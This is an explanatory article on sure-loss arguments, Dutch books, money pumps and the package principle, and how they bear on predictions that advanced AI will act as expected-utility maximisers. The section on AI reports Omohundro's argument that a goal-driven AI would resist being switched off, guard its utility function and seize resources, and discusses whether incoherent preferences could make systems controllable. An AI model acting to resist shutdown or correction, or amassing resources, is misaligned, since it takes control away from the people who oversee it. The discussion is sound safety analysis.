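# The package principle and sure-loss arguments for coherent preferences in AI agents

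## What are sure-loss arguments, and why are they applied to AI?

Sure-loss arguments belong to decision theory, the study of rational choice. Each starts with an agent whose beliefs or preferences break some proposed rule, then shows that the agent would accept a set of deals that leaves it worse off whatever happens. The conclusion is that the beliefs or preferences were flawed to begin with. Philosophers and economists have long used these arguments to defend the rules of probability and of expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty. Since about 2008, some AI researchers have instead used them to predict how very capable AI systems will behave. These researchers usually call them "coherence arguments", since a coherent agent is one that follows the rules.

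### Bets, credences and utilities

The simplest deal is a bet, in which the buyer pays a price and collects a fixed sum, called the stake, if some proposition is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* takes this standard form from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a ticket costs $6 and pays $10 if it rains tomorrow. The buyer gains $4 if it rains and loses $6 if it doesn't.

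An agent's credence in rain is its degree of belief that it will rain, on a scale from 0 to 1. Decision theorists usually assume that an agent's credences determine which prices it considers fair. If its credence in rain is 0.6, its fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains is $6, and it is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. The expected value of buying, which is the sum of the possible gain and loss weighted by their probabilities, is then zero: 0.6 × $4 − 0.4 × $6 = 0.

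Money is often a poor measure of what someone wants, though. Suppose someone can choose between $1 million for certain and a 50% chance of $3 million. The gamble is worth $1.5 million on average, but many sensible people would take the sure million because the first million would change their lives more than the next two. Decision theorists account for this with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. If getting nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 10 and $3 million has utility 16, then the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 16 = 8. The sure million has a utility of 10, so the agent prefers it. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling all three numbers or adding a thousand to each wouldn't change the choice.

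Both options in this example are prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always chooses the prospect with the highest expected utility, or acts as though it did.

### Four axioms and a theorem

The utilities 0, 10 and 16 were given without justification. Theorists instead start from an agent's preferences between pairs of prospects, which are easier to observe, and ask what pattern those preferences must have for utilities to match them. The usual answer is four axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives an everyday example of violating each one.

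Completeness is the axiom that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange may violate it. We can test whether an agent is indifferent between the two by making the apple slightly worse. An indifferent agent should then prefer the orange. If the agent still cannot choose, it has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

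Transitivity requires that if an agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Gustafsson's example of a violation is a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three. The drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three.

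Independence is the axiom that a preference between two prospects is unchanged when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Adding a one-in-three chance that the offer falls through and the agent gets nothing turns the sure million into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and the gamble on $3 million into a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Gustafsson imagines someone who now switches to the gamble because both options carry a risk of ending up with nothing, so they may as well try for the bigger prize. An expected-utility maximiser cannot switch. With the utilities above, the chance of $1 million still has the higher expected utility, about 6.7 against 5.3. No other utilities would allow the switch, because taking the sure million in the first choice means that $3 million has less than twice the utility of $1 million, while taking the gamble in the second means that it has more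 than twice.

The last axiom, Continuity, rules out infinitely strong preferences. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C must be better than B, and another must be worse. Someone violates Continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however tiny, for the second bar. People do accept a small risk of death when they cross roads to buy candy, which may weaken the sympathy many readers feel for this refusal.

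Representation theorems connect the axioms to utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s: if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

This result describes the pattern of an agent's choices and leaves open what goes on inside the agent. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an article for the online encyclopedia Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. If Robert succeeds, his spending will look like that of someone who puts a fixed price on a life, leaving aside purchases too large for the budget. This is true even if he finds the idea of such a price repugnant and never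 thinks of a number. If he funds everything that costs under $500,000 per life and nothing over $600,000, with no options in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 equally well.

An agent that satisfies the axioms acts as an expected-utility maximiser, but that doesn't explain why any agent should satisfy them. The coffee drinker might say that their preferences simply reflect how the coffee tastes. Sure-loss arguments are meant to give the coffee drinker a reason to satisfy the axioms.

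### Losing for certain

One way to lose for certain is through a money pump, a sequence of offers through which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's opening example, set in 1955, a university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also has an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). The candidate prefers C to A because C pays a lot more, but prefers B to C and A to B because in both cases the higher rank brings more prestige for only a little less money.

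The dean says he will swap contracts for a payment. The candidate, who holds A, pays him $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B back for A.

| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: full professor, $5,000 | C: assistant professor, $6,000 | $20 |
| 2 | C: assistant professor, $6,000 | B: associate professor, $5,500 | $40 |
| 3 | B: associate professor, $5,500 | A: full professor, $5,000 | $60 |

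The candidate now has the original job and $60 less, and the dean can start again. Each payment made sense given the candidate's preferences, because anyone who prefers one contract to another should be willing to pay at least a small sum to swap. The problem seems to be that the preferences run in a circle. An agent with such preferences can lose even without a crooked dean to exploit them. Yudkowsky's retelling uses pizza toppings instead of contracts and a penny instead of $60, and the penny can represent time that the agent wastes going around the circle and that nobody else gains.

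The candidate did not know what was coming, and Gustafsson accepts that losing to someone better informed need not be irrational. He therefore counts something as a money-pump argument only if the agent knows all the offers in advance and still ends up paying. The dean's scheme fails that test, and Gustafsson devotes much of his book to building more elaborate pumps that pass it. He finds them for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. For Continuity, he finds only nearly a sure loss, in which the agent pays a fixed sum to change its chances by an arbitrarily small amount.

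Gustafsson argues that preferences that would force a sure loss in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, even if no one is likely to meet such a dean, because whether an agent is rational should not depend on luck.

The other classic case is the Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose it money whatever happens. A bookmaker can construct such a set against any agent whose betting prices break the rules of probability. This theorem goes back to a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

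### The argument about AI

The version that concerns AI fits in three lines.

1. An agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser is exploitable: some series of deals, each acceptable to it, would leave it worse off for certain by its own standards.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be exploitable.
3. So advanced AI systems will act as expected-utility maximisers.

The first premise is philosophical. Supporting it requires a sure-loss argument for each of the four axioms, plus the representation theorem to get from the axioms to utilities. The second premise is new and is a forecast. Gustafsson can ignore how often anyone runs into a money pump, because he is studying what rationality requires. Someone predicting what an AI system will do has to explain how the exploitable preferences would disappear.

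The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered an early explanation in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. He laid out the steps in a short talk that March and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Omohundro's example of a circular preference is an agent that would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis, and so drives round and round, using up time and energy. Competition tends to remove habits like this. Traders look for each other's mistakes and take money from whoever makes them, and animals face similar pressure from natural selection. But both pressures act only on the weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting.

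Omohundro argues that an AI system able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for every possible vulnerability in its design and remove those that didn't take too many resources to fix, without waiting for a competitor to exploit them. In his account, this process would eventually produce a system that acts as if it maximised expected utility and revised its credences in the standard way as evidence came in.

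Yudkowsky's argument, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, relies less on self-improvement. His agent pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 more to go on to San Jose, and another $50 to return to Berkeley. Almost any process that makes a system more capable would tend to eliminate this behaviour. The programmers would notice the $150 loss and object. A training method that rewards good results would favour versions of the system that stayed in Berkeley. The system itself might see that it was wasting money. The argument doesn't require anyone to know the axioms, only that a person or selection process responds to the loss.

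Yudkowsky's conclusion is also more guarded than the third line above. Perfect coherence takes more computation than any real system has, so a real system will break the rules somewhere. He expects that humans will not be able to say where in advance, because a much more capable system should be able to find and fix any mistake that is simple enough for people to predict and serious enough to be worth noticing. He expects this by default but allows for exceptions. A system with an unusual design might be one, as might a system that gets its power from sheer computing resources and cannot modify itself. He also allows that there could be a better way of making decisions that nobody has discovered yet.

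If the argument works, people can use it to reason about machines that nobody has built. They could treat a system as having some utility function and work out what follows, without knowing whether it ran on neural networks or something else. Omohundro thought that a good deal followed, most of it alarming, and made the case with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot would try to stop people from switching it off, because it could not win games while it was off. It would guard its utility function, since a future version with a different goal would not play chess. It would also try to acquire computers, energy and materials, because these help with almost any goal, including chess. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

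The argument also bears on controlling AI, because a designer might hope to make a system safer by giving it preferences that no utility function fits, such as preferences with gaps. On Arbital, Yudkowsky grants that this may be possible but expects it to be difficult, because the designer would have to keep both the training that makes the system more capable and the system's own efforts to improve itself from making those preferences coherent. He also warns against adopting a safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced AI turned out not to be coherent.

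How much of this follows is disputed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, found a pressure towards coherence but no guarantee that advanced systems would reach it. The first premise also raises a difficulty. The candidate in the dean's office accepted three swaps one after another, but would have refused them as a single proposal to pay $60 and keep the same contract. The bets in a Dutch book can likewise be acceptable separately but not together, and they may all be offered at once, so anyone who adds them up can foresee the loss. Many sure-loss arguments therefore rely on the package principle, the assumption that bets acceptable one at a time are also acceptable together. An agent that rejected this principle could find every deal attractive and still refuse the combination that ruins it, which raises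 the question of whether an agent may reject it.

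## What is the package principle, and which arguments use it?

The package principle has two forms. In the acceptability form, bets that are acceptable one at a time are also acceptable together. In the price form, a bundle of bets is worth the sum of what the bets are worth individually. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses the acceptability form, while Alan Hájek's survey article of the same name uses the price form. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a 2013 post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, states as a premise that an agent that ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for both, which is the price form.

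The price form is stronger than the acceptability form. If two tickets are worth $40 each to an agent, the price form makes the pair worth exactly $80, whereas the acceptability form requires only that the agent be willing to pay at least $80 for the pair. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, mentions someone who would pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together cover the same risks. Suppose they would pay up to $100 for fire cover, $100 for flood cover and $250 for a policy that covers both. They would accept each narrow policy at $100 and both at $200, as the acceptability form requires, but they violate the price form because the bundle is worth $50 more to them than its parts.

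This difference disappears if the agent will sell at the same price it will pay, as Dutch book arguments usually assume. The package principle would then require someone willing to sell either policy for $100 to sell both for $200, but a person who values the two together at $250 would refuse.

The philosopher Frederic Schick, who attacked the principle in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), called the price form value additivity. If v(A) is the value of A to the agent, value additivity says that

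v(A and B) = v(A) + v(B).

Subtracting v(B) from both sides gives an equivalent statement:

v(A and B) − v(B) = v(A).

The left side is now the extra value that A brings to an agent that already has B. So under value additivity, A is worth the same whether or not the agent has B. This is false for shoes, since a left shoe is worth much more to someone who has the matching right shoe. A Dutch book argument works only if value additivity holds for bets.

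### A Dutch book, line by line

Suppose h and k are two propositions that cannot both be true, such as "Stewball wins the race" and "Molly wins the race" (the horses are from Skyrms's *Coherence*). An agent has a credence of 0.4 in each and 0.6 in "h or k". The addition rule of probability requires its credence in "h or k" to be the sum of the other two, 0.8.

A bettor who notices this offers three trades, each for a ticket that pays $100. The agent buys a ticket on h for $40, buys a ticket on k for $40, and sells the bettor a ticket on "h or k" for $60. The table shows the agent's net gain or loss on each trade.

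| Trade | h is true | k is true | Neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket on h for $40 | +$60 | −$40 | −$40 |
| Buys the ticket on k for $40 | −$40 | +$60 | −$40 |
| Sells the ticket on "h or k" for $60 | −$40 | −$40 | +$60 |
| All three trades | −$20 | −$20 | −$20 |

The payoffs on the tickets cancel. If either horse wins, the agent collects $100 on a ticket it bought and pays out $100 on the ticket it sold. If neither wins, no ticket pays. The agent has paid $80 and received $60 for the tickets, so it loses $20 whatever happens.

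The argument that the agent will accept this loss has five lines.

1. The agent's credence in h is 0.4, so it is willing to buy the ticket on h for $40.
2. Its credence in k is 0.4, so it is willing to buy the ticket on k for $40.
3. Its credence in "h or k" is 0.6, so it is willing to sell that ticket for $60.
4. **So it is willing to make all three trades together.**
5. All three trades together lose it $20 whatever happens.

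Lines 1 to 3 each concern one trade in isolation, and line 5 is arithmetic. Line 4 assumes that an agent willing to make each trade separately is also willing to hold all three bets together, and only the package principle justifies that step.

Because the prices are exactly fair by the agent's own credences, it is indifferent to each trade. The bettor can give it a positive reason to make each trade by improving each price by a dollar. The agent then buys the first two tickets for $39 each and sells the third for $61, and it still loses $17.

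The bettor can also profit when the combined ticket is too expensive. In Skyrms's example, a bookmaker will buy or sell a contract on Stewball for one ounce of gold, a contract on Molly for one ounce, and a contract on either horse for four. Each winning contract pays a pound of gold. A customer with two ounces buys the two separate contracts and sells the bookmaker the combined one. The customer then has four ounces, and the contracts' payoffs cancel out. Repeating the trades with twice as many contracts leaves the customer with eight ounces.

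Line 4 also appears as an axiom in the theory of desirable gambles, a mathematical framework that can describe agents without exact credences. A gamble is a list of what the agent would gain or lose in each possible case, like a row of the table. Two axioms of the standard theory, which Wheeler (2025) sets out in *Function-coherent gambles*, are that the sum of two desirable gambles is desirable and that a gamble that loses in every case is never desirable. If the agent finds the first three rows of the table desirable, the bottom row must be desirable by the first axiom but cannot be by the second.

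Wheeler regards the ban on sure losses as a condition of rationality. He thinks the axiom about sums is different because it assumes that utility is linear, meaning each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. He considers the case for that assumption weak, and replaces the axiom with one that adds up the utilities of the payoffs and converts the total back into money.

### Why the prices add up

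The M-Phi post shows what the price form contributes to the mathematics. Write the stakes as a list, (100, 100, −100), with a minus sign for the ticket the agent sells, and write the credences as (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). To find the price of the whole book, multiply each stake by its credence and add the results:

100 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.4 − 100 × 0.6 = 20.

The same calculation gives the payoff if we replace the credences with 1 for each true proposition and 0 for each false one. If h is true, the list is (1, 0, 1) and the payoff is 100 + 0 − 100 = 0. The payoff is also 0 in the other two cases, so the agent pays $20 for the book and gets nothing back in any case.

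The first calculation depends on the package principle, because the prices an agent would pay for the tickets separately add up to the price it would pay for the bundle only if the principle is true. The second calculation doesn't, because it adds the dollars the tickets pay out, and that total is the same however anyone values the tickets.

The post also explains a geometrical proof, due to de Finetti, that a bettor can find such a book against any credences that break the rules of probability. The proof treats each list as a point in space. The three possible cases are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and the credences that obey the rules are the points of the triangle with these corners. The agent's credences, (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), lie off the triangle. Compared with the nearest point on it, (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), the agent's first two credences are higher and the third is lower, all by the same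 amount. The bettor can therefore make the book by having the agent buy the first two tickets and sell the third, all for equal stakes.

### Books that need only one bet

The probability calculus has two other basic rules. No credence may be negative, and a tautology (a statement true by logic alone) must have a credence of 1. A bettor can exploit a violation of either rule with a single bet.

Suppose an agent's credence in rain is −0.1. Its fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is −$10, so it will sell the ticket at that price, which means paying someone $10 to take it. The agent loses $10 if it stays dry and $110 if it rains. If its credence in the tautology "it will rain or it won't" is 0.9, it will sell a $100 ticket on that tautology for $90 and then have to pay out $100. If that credence is 1.1, it will buy the same ticket for $110 and get only $100 back.

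These arguments don't use the package principle, because they involve no package. They still assume that an agent's credences determine the prices at which it will trade.

They also prove less than one might hope. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, argues that no bet could establish the rule against negative credences. Zero is just the number we use for the lowest possible credence, so no agent could go below it. If lower credences were possible, defenders of the probability rules would want an agent to have the lowest possible credence in a contradiction instead of 0. Armendt similarly says that this rule has the least content of the three, since it fixes a convenient but arbitrary scale.

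Many obvious mistakes don't expose an agent to a one-bet book. Pettigrew's character Cináed is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 20% confident that it won't. Neither credence is negative and neither concerns a tautology, so the bettor needs two bets. Cináed sells a $100 ticket on rain for $60 and a $100 ticket on no rain for $20. He collects $80 and will certainly have to pay out $100.

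Another of Pettigrew's characters, Aarav, is more confident that the Eiffel Tower is over 200 metres tall than that it is over 100 metres tall. If his credences are 0.7 and 0.5, he will buy a $100 ticket on the first claim for $70 and sell one on the second for $50. This leaves him down $20, and he cannot win it back, because if the ticket he bought pays $100, he owes $100 on the one he sold.

Cináed and Aarav could both avoid the loss by rejecting the package principle and refusing the pair of trades. The one-bet books would give neither of them a reason to change his credences.

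### Other arguments that depend on the principle

Hájek observes that most Dutch book arguments involve more than one bet, so they face the same difficulty. One of these arguments concerns conditional credence, an agent's credence in A on the supposition that B is true. The standard rule sets it equal to the credence in "A and B" divided by the credence in B. De Finetti linked conditional credence to a conditional bet, in which the seller refunds the price if B is false.

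Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in B, 0.5 in "not B" and 0.2 in "A and B". The rule gives a conditional credence of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, but the agent acts as though it were 0.6. It therefore pays $60 for a conditional bet that returns $100 if A and B are true and refunds the $60 if B is false. It also sells a $100 ticket on "A and B" for $20 and a $60 ticket on "not B" for $30. The agent considers each trade fair, but together they lose it $10 in every case.

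The argument for countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinite lists of propositions, needs a stronger package principle. Suppose a lottery draws one whole number, with no upper limit, and an agent has a credence of 0 in each number. The agent would give away a ticket that pays $100 if a particular number comes up, because it is sure that number won't. If it gives away a ticket on every number, it is certain to owe $100. No finite set of tickets guarantees a loss, so the argument works only if the agent must also accept infinitely many acceptable bets together. Hájek considers the principle especially doubtful in this form.

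The M-Phi post uses the price form in two more arguments. The first supports the Principal Principle, the rule that agents should base their credences on objective chances. An agent that breaks it will pay more for some book of bets than the book's average payoff, whichever of the possible chances is the real one. This is weaker than a true Dutch book, since the agent might get lucky and make money. The second argument supports Conditionalization, the rule that after an agent learns some evidence, its credence in A should equal its old credence in A given that evidence. Here the book combines bets placed before the evidence arrives with bets placed afterwards. Money pumps also spread their offers over time, so the agent can take its earlier deals into account.

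Some versions of the Dutch book argument rely on the package principle without stating it. Pettigrew's version has three premises. The first gives the price an agent must pay for a bet, the second is the theorem that a bettor can always construct a book, and the third says that credences are irrational if they require a series of decisions that is sure to leave the agent worse off than some other series. The package principle is needed to get from the first premise to the third. If a rule fixes the price of each bet without regard to the agent's other bets, an agent that follows it for every bet on offer buys the whole book. An agent that rejected the package principle would accept the rule only for bets offered in isolation. Pettigrew also assumes that the agent is risk-neutral and values money linearly, and he acknowledges that neither assumption is realistic.

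### Schick on simultaneous bets

Suppose the bettor offers all three trades on h, k and "h or k" at once, and the agent can see the whole table, including the bottom row. Schick objects that the agent may decline. Its credences determine what each bet is worth separately, but they determine what the bets are worth together only if its values are additive. The Dutch book therefore shows only that the agent's credences are improper or its values are not additive. The usual argument concludes that the credences are improper without ruling out non-additive values. The philosopher Henry Kyburg had already raised a similar objection in 1978.

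Armendt, who defends a version of the Dutch book argument, separates two equalities that it needs. In the example they are

v(ticket on h) + v(ticket on k) = v(both tickets) = v(ticket on "h or k").

The second equality is hard to reject. Together, the two tickets pay $100 if h is true, $100 if k is true and nothing otherwise, which is what the ticket on "h or k" pays. An agent that valued the pair differently from the single ticket would be giving two values to the same thing, a fault that Armendt calls "divided-mind inconsistency". He thinks this was at least part of what Frank Ramsey had in mind when he wrote that the choices of anyone who broke the laws of probability would depend on how the options were presented, "which would be absurd".

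The first equality is value additivity, and an agent can reject it without being inconsistent in this way. Suppose it values each ticket at $40 on its own, both tickets together at $60, and the ticket on "h or k" at $60. In Schick's terms, the ticket on k adds only $20 if the agent already holds the ticket on h. When the bettor offers all three trades, the agent sees that it would be paying $80 for a pair worth $60 and getting a fair price for the third ticket, so it refuses, even though its credences still break the addition rule.

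A defender of the argument could instead assume only that, for each pair of mutually exclusive propositions, the agent's values are additive in at least one betting situation, rather than in all of them. This would be enough if an agent's credence in a proposition is the same whether a dollar or a house is at stake, as it is on Armendt's account of belief, which is the usual one. For example, tickets that pay $100 might affect each other's value while tickets that pay $1 do not. The bettor could then use $1 tickets, the agent would lose 20 cents, and the fault would have to lie in its credences.

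Schick also rejects this assumption. It has to hold for every pair of mutually exclusive propositions, and he sees no reason why a rational agent's values must be additive even once for each pair.

In the example, suppose the agent prices single tickets by its credences whatever the stake, and always values the pair the same as the ticket on "h or k". If the tickets pay S dollars, their separate values add up to 0.4S + 0.4S = 0.8S, while the pair is worth 0.6S. These amounts differ at every stake above zero and would be equal only if the agent's credences obeyed the addition rule, so anyone who assumes they are equal at some such stake has assumed what the argument was supposed to prove. The defender needs a separate reason to think the values are additive, such as evidence that small bets leave each other's value unchanged.

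## When is it reasonable to accept each bet but refuse them all together?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of a traveller to show that bets can be acceptable separately but not together. The traveller has $4 and needs $2 for the bus home. Someone offers two $2 bets, either of which could win enough to buy a newspaper for the ride. The traveller is happy to take one, because the other $2 still covers the fare, but won't take both, because losing both would mean walking home.

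The traveller seems sensible, and a variant of the case from Armendt shows that an expected-utility maximiser could behave the same way. This traveller has $2, the bus costs $1, and a cab, which the traveller would prefer, costs $6. Two bets are available on one roll of a die, each risking $1 to win $6. One wins on a six and the other on a five. Suppose walking has a utility of 0, the bus 8 and the cab 10. Without a bet, the traveller takes the bus and gets 8. One bet gives a one-in-six chance of the cab and otherwise leaves the bus fare, so expected utility rises to about 8.3. Both bets together give a one-in-three chance of the cab, but otherwise the traveller has to walk, so expected utility falls to about 3.3. Armendt comments that the dollars don't measure everything at stake, since the traveller also cares about the walk.

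### Two good bets that make a bad pair

The same pattern can arise when utility rises smoothly with money, not only when a single dollar decides whether someone rides the bus or walks. Suppose an agent has $100, and its utility is the logarithm of its total wealth. Every doubling of its wealth is then equally good, so going from $50 to $100 is as much of an improvement as going from $100 to $200. Someone offers it a bet on a fair coin: it wins $70 on heads and loses $40 on tails.

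If the agent accepts, it ends up with $170 or $60, so its expected utility is

½ log 170 + ½ log 60 = ½ log (170 × 60) = ½ log 10,200.

If the agent declines, it keeps $100, which has a utility of log 100, or ½ log 10,000. Accepting has a higher expected utility, ½ log 10,200, so it accepts. The gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent values as highly as the gamble. Here it is the square root of 10,200, or about $101, about a dollar more than the agent has now.

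Now suppose it could take two of these bets, on separate tosses.

| Result | Probability | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1/4 | $240 |
| One head, one tail | 1/2 | $130 |
| Two tails | 1/4 | $20 |

The expected utility is ¼ log 240 + ½ log 130 + ¼ log 20, or ¼ log (240 × 130 × 130 × 20). The certainty equivalent is therefore the fourth root of 81,120,000, about $94.90. This is less than $100, so the agent refuses the pair, even though it would accept either bet separately and the pair would make $30 on average.

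Two bets on the same toss are worse still. The middle row no longer applies, and the agent ends up with either $240 or $20. The product of these amounts is only 4,800, so the certainty equivalent is about $69.

The second bet is worse for the agent than the first because losing the same amount lowers its utility more when it is poorer. Losing the first $40 takes away 40% of its wealth, and losing another $40 takes away two-thirds of what is left. If utility is the natural logarithm of wealth, the first loss lowers it by 0.51 and the second by 1.10. The first $70 gain raises it by 0.53, but the second raises it by only 0.34.

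An agent with wealth w accepts the bet if (w + 70)(w − 40) is more than w², which is true when w is above $93.33. Our agent is only just above this threshold, and losing one bet would take it far below.

A theorem in the economist Paul Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) explains why the threshold matters. Samuelson had offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One of them refused but said he would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that if an expected-utility maximiser would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it might reach during the series, it would also refuse the series. Such an agent would refuse the last bet however the earlier ones had gone. Knowing this, it would also refuse the one before, and so on back to the first.

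The theorem also works in reverse. If an agent would accept a bet at every level of wealth it might reach, it should accept any number of independent bets of that kind. The agent with $100 fails this condition, because it would turn the bet down if it had only $60.

Samuelson adds that small bets are much easier to combine, because utility is almost a straight line over a narrow range of wealth. If we shrink the stakes to a tenth, so that the agent wins $7 or loses $4, one bet is worth $1.35 to it and two bets on separate tosses are worth $2.71, almost exactly twice as much. The package principle fails badly for this agent only when the stakes are large compared with its wealth.

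### Bets that replace or complete each other

Economists call two goods substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Bets can be either. For the agent with $100, the two coin bets are substitutes. Hájek gives an example of complements in which neither bet's prize is enough to buy a bus ticket, but the two prizes together are. Someone might pay almost nothing for either bet alone and a lot for both.

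*Dutch books* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2002) describes a roulette player who, for a psychological reason, sees bets as substitutes for each other. The wheel has 37 numbers, and a $1 bet on the right one returns $36. The player will gladly bet on any single number, because this makes a win possible. A second bet improves the odds but doesn't bring the same hope. Betting on all 37 numbers costs $37 and returns $36, so the player can like every bet and still refuse the full set. Diecidue and Wakker nonetheless consider these preferences irrational, and refusing the full set doesn't prove that the player was right to like each bet.

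Bets on opposite outcomes are often complements, because each one insures against losing the other. Suppose the agent with $100 can have a ticket that pays $20 if a coin lands heads. With logarithmic utility, it values this ticket at about $9.54, and it values a ticket that pays $20 on tails the same. Together the two tickets are worth exactly $20, since one of them is certain to pay. The agent's credences in heads and tails are both 0.5, but someone who inferred them from the separate prices would get about 0.48 for each, which add up to less than 1. The shortfall comes entirely from the agent's aversion to risk.

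Limited funds can have the same effect even on an agent that doesn't mind risk. Three of the original coin bets could lose $120 in total. An agent with $100 can't pay that, so it may have to refuse the third bet however good the odds are.

Sometimes one bet changes the chance of winning another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour should make him less confident about her mood. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, a post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, describes an agent that has already placed a large bet that it will buy no more bets that day. The agent now has a good reason to refuse almost any offer, however attractive it would otherwise be.

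### Why prices in dollars need not add up

The agent with $100 breaks both forms of the package principle, yet it maximises expected utility and its credences obey the rules of probability. Its dollar price for the package differs from the sum of its prices for the individual bets because it cares about its total wealth, and each bet changes how the next would affect that total. Non-additive dollar prices are therefore not evidence of incoherence.

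If the package principle applied to every bet in dollars, many ordinary preferences would count as irrational. Diecidue and Wakker define a book as a set of preferences that would add up to a certain loss if someone combined them, whether or not anyone ever does. They prove that an agent with complete and transitive preferences and a fair price for every gamble is free of such books only if it maximises expected monetary value, which rules out any aversion to risk in money. For example, the agent with $100 prefers $9.60 to the ticket on heads, and also to the ticket on tails. If it sold both tickets at that price, it would get $19.20 for a pair that is certain to pay $20. In practice it would refuse, because it can see that it would be giving up a sure $20.

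Some risk-averse agents price a set of bets at the sum of their separate prices, as long as the bets are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't help you predict another. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, identified every pricing rule that has this property and never prices one bet below another when the first is sure to pay at least as much. An expected-utility maximiser can follow such a rule only if its attitude to a given bet never changes with its wealth. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, and agents that maximise expected value are a limiting case. The other possible rules are weighted averages of the prices these agents would set.

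Suppose an agent's utility from gaining x dollars is −e^(−x/100). The bet that wins $70 or loses $40 is then worth 58 cents to the agent, and two such bets on separate tosses are worth exactly twice as much, $1.16. But if both bets are on the same toss, the agent would pay up to $21.19 to avoid them.

*Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) gives a simpler pricing rule that shows why. The rule prices a gamble at its average payoff minus a fixed multiple of its variance, which measures how spread out the payoffs are. The variances of independent bets add up, so a second toss at the same stake doubles the deduction, while doubling the stake on a single toss quadruples it.

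These agents are little help in building a Dutch book, because the book against someone who violates the addition rule needs tickets on "Stewball wins", "Molly wins" and "one of them wins", which are not independent. Mu and colleagues note that if prices must also add up for dependent bets, the only possible pricing rule is expected value.

This suggests that "the agent would accept this bet" is an incomplete description. In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson quotes the philosopher Lara Buchak's observation that, in decision theory, we cannot fully describe taking a bet without specifying what the agent already holds. The agent with $100 accepts a coin bet when it holds no others and refuses the same bet when it already holds one. These two choices lead to different final amounts of money, so the agent hasn't changed its mind.

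### Two kinds of non-separable value

Philosophers call an agent's values separable if it can value each part of something without considering the rest. The value of a bet can be non-separable in two ways, which are easy to confuse when discussing the package principle. In the first, dependence on holdings, the value of a bet depends on what else the agent has. In the second, dependence on what might have happened, the value of an outcome depends on what the agent would have received had the world turned out differently.

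The two coin bets on a single toss show where each could come in.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting wealth | $100 | $100 |
| First bet | +$70 | −$40 |
| Second bet | +$70 | −$40 |
| Final wealth | $240 | $20 |

An expected-utility maximiser adds up the money in each column, finds the utility of the total, multiplies it by the column's probability, and sums the results across columns. The value of a bet depends on the agent's other holdings because amounts in the same column are combined before their utility is calculated. A second loss of $40 is worse than the first, since the agent suffers both in the same world.

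Outcomes in different columns never combine in this way. Having $20 after tails is equally bad whether heads would have brought $240 or nothing. An agent that thinks otherwise violates the Independence axiom.

When economists first debated Independence in the early 1950s, some objected that it ruled out complementary goods. *The Early Debates*, on the History of Economic Thought (HET) Website, uses an example to show why it does not. Suppose you would rather win a plane ticket to Paris than one to London. Now suppose each ticket is only 80% likely, with a 20% chance of getting London theatre vouchers instead. The vouchers would complement a trip to London, but you can never win both, so they give you no reason to switch to the London ticket.

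If a free showing of a film set in Paris replaces the vouchers, you might spend it regretting your bad luck if you had just missed a trip to Paris, but enjoy it if you had only missed a trip to London. If this leads you to choose the London ticket, you have violated Independence, because the film's value to you depends on which trip you could have won but didn't.

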